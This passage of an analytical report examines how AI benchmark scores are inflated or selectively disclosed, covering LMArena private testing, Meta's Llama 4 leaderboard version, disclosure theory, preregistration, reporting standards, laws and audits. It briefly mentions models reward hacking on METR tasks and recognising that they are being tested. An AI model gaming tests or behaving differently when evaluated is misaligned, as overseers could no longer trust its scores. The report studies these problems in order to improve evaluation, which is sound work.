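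The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. More variants cannot give a smaller gain if everything else stays the same. By the table above, the first figure implies that the variants' ratings have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. This supports LMArena's complaint that the size of the gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

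LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If each vote is a coin toss between evenly matched models, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high, and the highest-rated of 27 about 13. A gain of that size matters near the top of a crowded leaderboard, but it is far less than 100 points.

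Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, since 17 points is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But the researchers' point was that a company benefits from this noise if it can submit two copies and keep the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, and some of that gap is probably real.

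LMArena defends private testing by arguing that it helps developers find their best model, and that the effect of luck on the model's score disappears as new votes arrive after release. Both arguments have some merit. If the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner of a 3,000-vote test would appear to be 42 points above average and would actually be about 38 above. Most of the developer's gain would come from choosing a better model, at least as judged by people voting on the site.

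Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues raised their number of variants from one to three, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. LMArena replied that the result does not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge. The experiment does show that a developer can train a model to suit this kind of test, and the next case suggests that a developer can also train one to suit human voters.

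### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In the announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable model was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

A fall this large could not come from luck in choosing among equally good variants. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. With *style control*, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped to fifth. Ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal ratings.

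Meta had described the model as "experimental", so its claim was literally true. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025) on 8 April, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. In remarks that Willison posted on 1 May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called such leaderboards easy to game. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

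The practice may have gone beyond one leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In a table made this way, every score can be accurate even though no single model achieved them all. If one version scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80, the table shows 80 for both.

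Meta lost some credibility over the episode. A year later, Kahn (2026) recalled it in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* and treated Meta's new scores as provisional until independent experts had checked them.

LMArena tightened its labelling rules in stages. In its *Leaderboard Policy* of 27 May, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. From 18 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model tested anonymously before release got a "preliminary" label until it had enough new votes.

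By April 2026, a developer that wanted a rating before release also had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model to the public. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a model will lose its place if the rated and released versions differ. These rules directly address what Meta did, and the new votes should remove most of the luck.

Arena did not adopt the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete, but Arena will not stop a public model's test once it has begun. Readers can see from the label that a score may change, but not whether it belongs to the only variant tested or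 the best of 27.

### Why silence should look like bad news

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argued that under certain conditions sellers will reveal bad results without being forced to.

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Developers may stay silent but cannot lie, and each wants readers to think as well of its model as possible. If everyone below 0.5 stayed silent, readers would estimate a silent developer's score at 0.25, the average of the hidden scores. A developer with 0.4 would then do better by publishing. Once everyone above 0.25 had published, the estimate for the rest would fall to 0.125, and those above that would publish too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues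 until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

The argument holds only if readers know that a result exists, can trust the scores developers publish, and draw the right conclusion when a developer doesn't publish one. It also assumes that publishing costs nothing. The first condition is the least likely to hold for AI, because the developer may never have run the test.

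### When there may be no result

Ronald Dye dropped that condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, a seller sometimes has no information and cannot prove it. A seller with bad news can then stay silent and hope buyers think it has no information.

Let q be the probability that a developer has no test result, and suppose again that scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Developers with a score below some threshold t stay silent. Silence then comes from two groups. The untested developers make up a share q of all developers, and their models would score 1/2 on average. Those hiding a score make up (1 − q)t, with an average of t/2. A reader who understands this estimates a silent developer's score at

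(q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2) / (q + (1 − q)t)

A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√q − q) / (1 − q) = √q / (1 + √q)

At this threshold, the share of developers who are silent is √q. Among silent developers, the share who really have no result is q / √q, which is also √q.

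| Chance of no result (q) | Scores that stay hidden | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 9% | Below 0.23 | 30% | 70% |
| 1% | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a small chance that a developer has no result therefore lets many others hide theirs. When only 1% of developers have no result, 10% stay silent, and nine in ten of those are hiding one. As q approaches 0, so does the threshold, and the model reproduces Grossman and Milgrom's finding.

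If developers can list a test as "pending" without being checked, those with poor scores will do so too, and readers will learn no more from the label than from a blank. A list of pending tests becomes credible when an outsider can confirm that the tests have not finished, for example from the contract with the testing laboratory or the logs of the test system. Developers who have no result can then prove it. Those who cannot prove it can no longer use "pending" to hide a poor score, so the unravelling argument applies to them.

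A deadline helps even without an outside check, because the longer a developer stays silent, the less likely it is to have no result. Suppose readers put the chance that it has no result at 25% at launch and 1% three months after the promised date. A developer with a score of 0.2 benefits from silence at launch, when readers assume that a developer who publishes nothing would score 0.33. Three months after the deadline they assume 0.09, so it would do better to publish.

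### Are readers sceptical enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested the theory in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. Every receiver knew that the number existed, so silence should have meant a 1.

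Senders in the laboratory usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding low numbers worked to their advantage because receivers, on average, guessed too high when the sender revealed nothing. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round. A company choosing an AI system has more at stake than laboratory players and may think harder about a missing score. But readers of model reports seldom find out what the missing score was, so they rarely get the feedback that made receivers more sceptical.

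Even a minority of trusting readers can change what developers publish. Suppose every developer has a result, but a share λ of readers treat a silent developer as average and put its score at 1/2. The others correctly put it at t/2. The threshold is then

t = λ × 1/2 + (1 − λ) × t/2, so t = λ / (1 + λ)

If a third of readers are trusting, the worst quarter of all results stays hidden, although nobody has the excuse of an unfinished test.

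Requiring developers to disclose results may not solve the problem if they can choose how to present them. In a later experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure*, the same three researchers made senders reveal the number but let them present it as a sum of up to 20 numbers. Senders with low numbers tended to choose long sums, and receivers tended to guess too high. Readers of a very long model report could similarly overrate a model if its bad score is in a footnote.

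### Choosing the benchmarks

Readers notice a missing score only if they expect to see it, and readers of AI launch announcements have few firm expectations. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of about 230 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% were highlighted for only one model. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, was in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common was in 24.5%.

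This variety would let a developer choose flattering tests with little risk of anyone noticing. If two equally good models are each as likely as the other to win on any of 20 benchmarks, there is a 74% chance that each wins at least eight. Each developer could then publish a table of correct results for eight benchmarks on which its own model beats the other.

The figures do not establish that developers choose tests this way, because the study covers only the results they published, not those they left out. Some of the variety has innocent causes. Of the benchmarks, 28.1% first came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them, and a model for a special purpose needs special tests. But even well-known benchmarks appear in some announcements and not in others, and readers usually cannot find the missing scores elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark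 pairs in their database had scores from only one party.

Developers also change what they say a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer with a weak reasoning result could report a programming score under that heading instead. Some relabelling is reasonable, since writing a program takes reasoning, but a reader comparing two "reasoning" scores may be comparing different tests.

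If developers all reported a fixed core of benchmarks for each kind of model, readers could again see when a result had been left out. Developers could still add other tests. However, they would aim their training at the core benchmarks, which would need regular replacement as models mastered them.

### Writing the plan down first

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan for a test before running it. For the Heron 2 test described earlier, Northgate could have registered this:

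> On 6 October 2026, Northgate will start testing Heron 2 (heron-2-2026-09-14, high effort) on the 80 Python tasks in PatchYard 1.3. Heron 2 will make five attempts at each task, with up to 2 million tokens per attempt. Northgate will count refusals as failures and report the average. It has not run any other version of Heron 2 on these tasks. It will publish the score by 30 October, whatever it is.

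Registering the plan prevents several of the choices that inflate results and, in Dye's terms, lowers q. Northgate can't switch from the average to the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries after seeing which looks better. Readers know how many versions were tested, so they can judge how much luck to allow for. They can also see when the result is overdue, as with a dated pending entry.

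Medicine has the longest experience with selective publication. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of antidepressants with the 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those had appeared in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were unpublished, 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 had been reported as negative or questionable. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The researchers could work this out only because the FDA had a list of all the trials.

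Someone needs to check published results against the registered plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, and the reported outcomes exactly matched the plan in only nine. In many trials, the researchers had dropped some planned outcomes and added others without disclosing the changes. A registry of AI tests would probably have the same problem if nobody checked the reports.

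AI tests are also much easier to run in secret than drug trials. A developer could run a benchmark privately, see a good score and only then register the plan. Preregistration is therefore strongest when the developer cannot get the test cases in advance, as when an evaluator holds them privately. For public benchmarks, readers have to rely on the developer's statement about earlier runs, though a false statement would at least be a clear lie rather than an omission.

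Companies may object that a public plan would reveal an unreleased model. They could instead publish a hash of the plan and release the text at launch. But a company could then file ten hashed plans and reveal only the one that worked out, which is like reporting only the best of many runs. To prevent this, the registry would have to show how many plans each company had filed and publish all of them by a set date.

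Few published evaluations mention any such plan. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in the framework behind their *Evaluation Cards*, but the cards have no field for it. They cover only what appears in published results and leave earlier commitments to separate registration systems.

### Tests that cannot be planned

A more basic objection to fixed plans is that much useful testing is exploratory. People who probe a model for dangerous behaviour follow up whatever looks odd, and the most important discovery may be one nobody thought to look for, which a tester bound to a fixed plan would miss. Plans also go wrong, as when METR's reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking and had to change the scores.

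Testers who preregister can still respond to surprises. They can depart from the plan if they report the change and, where possible, the scores under both the original and revised plans. They can also explore beyond the plan, as long as they label those findings as exploratory.

The label matters because a search through many possible weaknesses will turn up some that appear only by chance. Suppose Northgate examines 40 types of task and finds that Heron 2 does unusually badly on one, tasks involving dates. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, about two of the 40 would look unusual by chance. Northgate can check whether the weakness is real by registering a second test, on new tasks involving dates, and publishing the result.

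Some discoveries need no second test. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model give working instructions for a weapon, that one success shows that the danger exists, however many attempts failed before it. Claims about how often an attack works or how much effort it takes do depend on the number of attempts, so testers should record it even when they didn't plan the testing in advance. They can also commit beforehand to the hours they will spend, the access they will have and the rule for publishing what they find, while leaving open what they will look for.

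## Standards, legal duties and how far reports comply

A developer that leaves out its token budget or an unflattering test usually breaks no rule, because most documents that set out how to report an evaluation are voluntary. The laws that require AI developers to publish test results are about catastrophic risks, so they barely affect the coding and mathematics scores in launch tables.

### STREAM

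The most detailed voluntary standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which developers use to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, set out what a model report should disclose about these benchmarks. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

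| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in question, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, who or what marked the answers, how far the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, techniques used to draw out performance |
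| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Human experts' scores and how the testers recruited them, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk, evidence that would overturn them, time allowed to study the results before release |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people mark the answers, and three only when a model does. The baseline group also has separate criteria for tests with and without a human comparison. A test with one kind of marker can therefore meet at most 23 criteria.

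A report partly satisfies a criterion if it includes every element of a stated minimum, and fully satisfies it if it also includes most or all of the elements listed for full credit. A report that lacks one element of the minimum gets the same score as one that omits the subject.

STREAM covers the decision that follows a test as well as the test setup. The developer should state which results would point to a dangerous ability, and whether it decided in advance what would change its mind. Otherwise a developer can see a score of 60% and then decide that only 70% would have been worrying.

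Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share such details with an outside body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This is better than only redacting the details, but readers learn little from the statement unless it specifies what the outside body checked.

STREAM ratings cover only how a test is reported, so a good rating does not mean that the test itself was good. The current version of the standard covers neither attempts to break a model's safeguards nor *uplift* studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, for example, an internet search.

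### Guidance from government institutes

NIST's guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers a much wider subject. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026, in three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Comments on another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened in November and close on 22 February.

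NIST did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the public can read only those that the commenters released themselves. Researchers at Princeton argued that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective and that NIST should treat reliability as a separate one. The draft focuses on capabilities but acknowledges that many of its practices also apply to other properties. A bank could read a report that correctly gives an agent's average score, with a confidence interval, and still not learn how often the agent gets the same task right three times in a row.

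The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that credentialing bodies, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results. It asks NIST to cover tests used for certification and to acknowledge readers without technical training. The request is reasonable, because an insurer who misreads a score may set the wrong premium for years. However, a guide written for engineers may be the wrong place to address those readers and uses.

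The International Network's best-practice document builds on the NIST draft and is meant for third-party evaluators. It is the first the Network has completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and any model that grades the answers, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. They should also record whether the tested model's safeguards were on and report any signs that it recognised the test.

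The Network's most demanding advice is that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on 70–80% of the questions and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. This stops them from fitting the prompt to the questions used for the final score, but it makes that score less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, only 100 to 150 questions would remain, and a score of 70% would have a standard error of 3.7 to 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the full set. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more.

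The document does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, the interpretation of results or *propensity* tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Developers have begun to write their own advice on testing propensity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The paper acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Anthropic's experience makes the advice useful, but the company also sells the models that would undergo such tests.

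Canada's guidance applies to any evaluator and any kind of test. ISED lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest, so a report could meet every STREAM criterion without mentioning that the developer paid the evaluator. ISED also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked.

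ISED recommends including a confidence interval in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. This is good advice for a single score, but when two models answer the same questions, their intervals can overlap even if one model really is better, as with the two email systems in the insurance example.

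STREAM, the Network's document and the Canadian guidance barely cover unfinished work. ISED asks for the "unknowns in the measurement process", and STREAM's criteria include how long the developer had to interpret results before release. Neither calls for a list of planned tests with dates, so a developer could follow both closely and still not explain why a cell in a results table is empty.

### What the laws require

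The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that covers reports on advanced models.

| | European Union: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Test setup | A detailed report to the regulator, with sample inputs and outputs | A published summary of risk assessments and their results | Close to California's |
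| Outside testing | Required under the code, with exceptions | The report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved | Close to California's |
| Unfinished work | Full report up to 15 business days late if an interim one is ready | Report due by release, with no list of pending tests | Close to California's |
| Enforcement | European Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | State attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

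The AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods and document the work. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to Meta.

The code comes closest to requiring the kind of record described earlier. An appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Roughly, internal validity means that the result is not an artefact of the test, and external validity means that it carries over to real use. Companies must also try to match the elicitation a realistic attacker could manage. Their reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the regulator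 can ask for more.

Signatories must test the model themselves and also appoint qualified independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator, but they must justify the omission. If independent evaluators took part, the signatory must attach any reports they produced.

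The full report goes to the Commission's AI Office, which can use it to challenge the developer. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so buyers and researchers learn little more than they did before.

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report before or when they deploy a new model, and a model card can serve as the report. The report must summarize the results, but it doesn't have to state the token budget, harness or number of attempts. A sentence such as "We assessed the model's biological risks and found them acceptable, with help from two outside evaluators" might come close to satisfying the law.

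The law has two useful rules on honesty. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If they redact part of a report, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, they must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers can then distinguish redacted information from information that was never in the report.

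California's definition of deployment is also relevant to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could still try to call a release an "experiment", but it would have to argue that it had opened the model to everyone mainly for testing. If that argument failed, the safety report would be due by the day of release instead of weeks later.

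New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The provision most relevant to test setups would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure. The governor signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of it with language close to California's. New York will still differ in some ways, including a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

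### Workado and unsupported accuracy claims

The US law most relevant to ordinary performance scores is consumer protection law, which is much older than AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats an advertisement as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for its claims when it made them.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would average 50%. Workado had said that the tool drew on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing.

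The case resembles the insurance company's check on its vendor, because the advertised figure may have been roughly right for one kind of text but was badly wrong for the kind most customers had. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order that bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado paid no fine, but it must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports.

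An earlier FTC case concerned IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias and that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC cited tests by NIST, a government agency, in which the company's algorithms were not among the best hundred.

These cases give vendors a reason to keep records, but the FTC's rule is poorly suited to the score tables published at model launches. It requires a company to have evidence for its claim, but not to publish its setup, hire an outside tester or list pending work. Workado's figure was 45 points too high. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a developer that gained three points by choosing the best of several runs, because a real test produced that score. OpenAI's disputed o3 score on FrontierMath also came from a real test.

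### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

None of these rules guarantees that readers can find out how a score was produced. *Evaluation Cards* includes the largest audit of whether they can. In 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body gives 101,955 and 12. The two result counts differ by about 0.1%, which is too little to affect the findings.

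The team first checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric was reported with the minimum settings needed to repeat the test, listed earlier. At least one setting was missing in 48,698 of 50,461 cases, or 96.5%. The maximum output length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. No agent result included the plan of steps or the limits.

Another comparison used 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and a third party had reported results. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, and the third parties' contained 16.6%. Differences in the models or benchmarks tested cannot explain this gap, because both groups reported on the same ones.

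These figures describe database entries, which may omit settings that the original documents report. Many entries come from leaderboards or community contributors. If a developer gave its temperature in a footnote and nobody copied it, the audit counted it as missing. This could affect developers more than third parties, whose results more often come from harness logs that a converter can read. Some reasoning models also don't let users set a temperature, so a blank there may not deprive the reader of any information. The 0.0% figure is therefore good evidence that anyone who relies on the collected public record will not find developers' settings, but weak evidence that developers disclose none at all.

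The audit's documentation score also needs caution. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in a 28-field scheme, equivalent to three complete fields. Many of the fields are filled from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark was probably among the 424 without one. If so, the low median partly reflects descriptions the project had not yet generated.

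Only one party reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, and it was usually a third party rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A single third-party score involves less of a conflict of interest than a developer's own, but nobody has checked it either.

In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than 5%. These cases are a tiny and unusual part of the database, since people tend to retest prominent models and suspicious results. Some of the 94 differences may also be due to the usual variation between repeated runs, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for.

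Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond is more reassuring, but the two findings are compatible because the database mixes many kinds of tests and setups. A disagreement between two reporters is therefore poor evidence that either exaggerated. Nearly all the records lack the settings, so readers usually cannot work out why the scores differ.

### Model reports compared with STREAM

An audit that reads the original documents avoids the problem of incomplete databases, but it can cover far fewer documents. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts rated the report separately. All three team members then discussed the ratings and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

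Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, and 16 were at least partly met by at least one. No single report came close to meeting all 16. The best-documented test in Claude 4's report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in Gemini's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report varied by test, meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one with long written answers about biological risks.

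Google, OpenAI and Anthropic often left out different details about nearly the same test. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, for example. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report with almost no extra effort by including the details the others gave.

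None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No report included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions. A sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic's report included results from a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether answering them required simple facts or a detailed plan. Companies have good reasons to protect such questions, but one partly redacted example would reveal little.

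The comparison probably makes the industry look better than it was. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose comparatively detailed reports, and some other companies had published no report for their leading models. However, all three team members had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the reports against their own idea of a good one. Because the three reports came out before STREAM, the ratings don't show how companies respond to the standard, and newer reports may be better or worse.

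### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Papers that introduce benchmarks do not always follow good reporting practice themselves. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older, static ones, such as sets of exam questions. They began the study because they had found two reported scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, and could not work out which to cite.

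They scored five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1), using each paper and its public code.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none identified its container image by a hash, though several gave a label. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it counted each type of failure in every test environment. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

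In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, the harness field, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average. The field averages 0.44, compared with 0.38 overall, and without it the agent average would fall to 0.36. They suggest that the field pulls the agent average down, but the gap comes from the other fields, especially cost.

The cost scores are doubtful. The paper on MBPP, a static programming test, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero although it also reported training time. If MBPP had also received zero, the static average would be 0.59 instead of 0.66, which would narrow the gap but still leave it large.

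One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, and according to the paper, a second rater could reasonably change two or three entries. Moving three agent entries by half a point each would change the agent average by less than 0.04. The sample is a bigger weakness, because twelve hand-picked, well-known papers, some several years old, are a poor basis for estimating what the whole field does today. For two of them, the auditor had only the abstract and the instructions in the code repository.

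The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that better logging software would help more than stricter reviewers, since a reviewer cannot recover a setting that nobody wrote down. Automatic logs would have filled in most of the missing costs and image hashes, but not information that a developer had and preferred to keep private. An audit of published papers cannot show how often developers withhold information in this way.

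### Is outside access enough?

Developers often answer doubts about their own reports by pointing out that outsiders have tested the model. Several leading companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title and discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

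The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro supports the objection. Google DeepMind's statement that outsiders had tested the model may be true, but it left out what they tested, how long they had and what they found. Two days with a model and six weeks both count as outside testing, but finding no problem in two days is much weaker evidence than finding none in six weeks. Access can also come with conditions that weaken what an evaluator publishes, such as OpenAI's right to approve METR's text.

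Some of the best evidence in this field depended on unusual access, such as Apollo Research's access to GPT-5.5's reasoning. Access is therefore worth demanding, and the argument that it proves little should not excuse a company that refuses it.

California's rule allows the weaker kind of claim, because a developer can comply by describing how far outsiders were involved. The EU code is stronger, because any reports from the outsiders must go to the regulator. The public can better judge an outside evaluator's work if the developer discloses who chose the tasks, what the evaluator could see, how long the test took, who paid and whether the developer could block publication. *Audit Cards* recommends disclosing several of these details, but no law discussed here requires a company to publish them all.

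The evaluator's control over the data also matters. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data only NIST can provide. An outsider allowed to rerun a developer's own public benchmark also has access, but can confirm little more than that the developer calculated its scores correctly.
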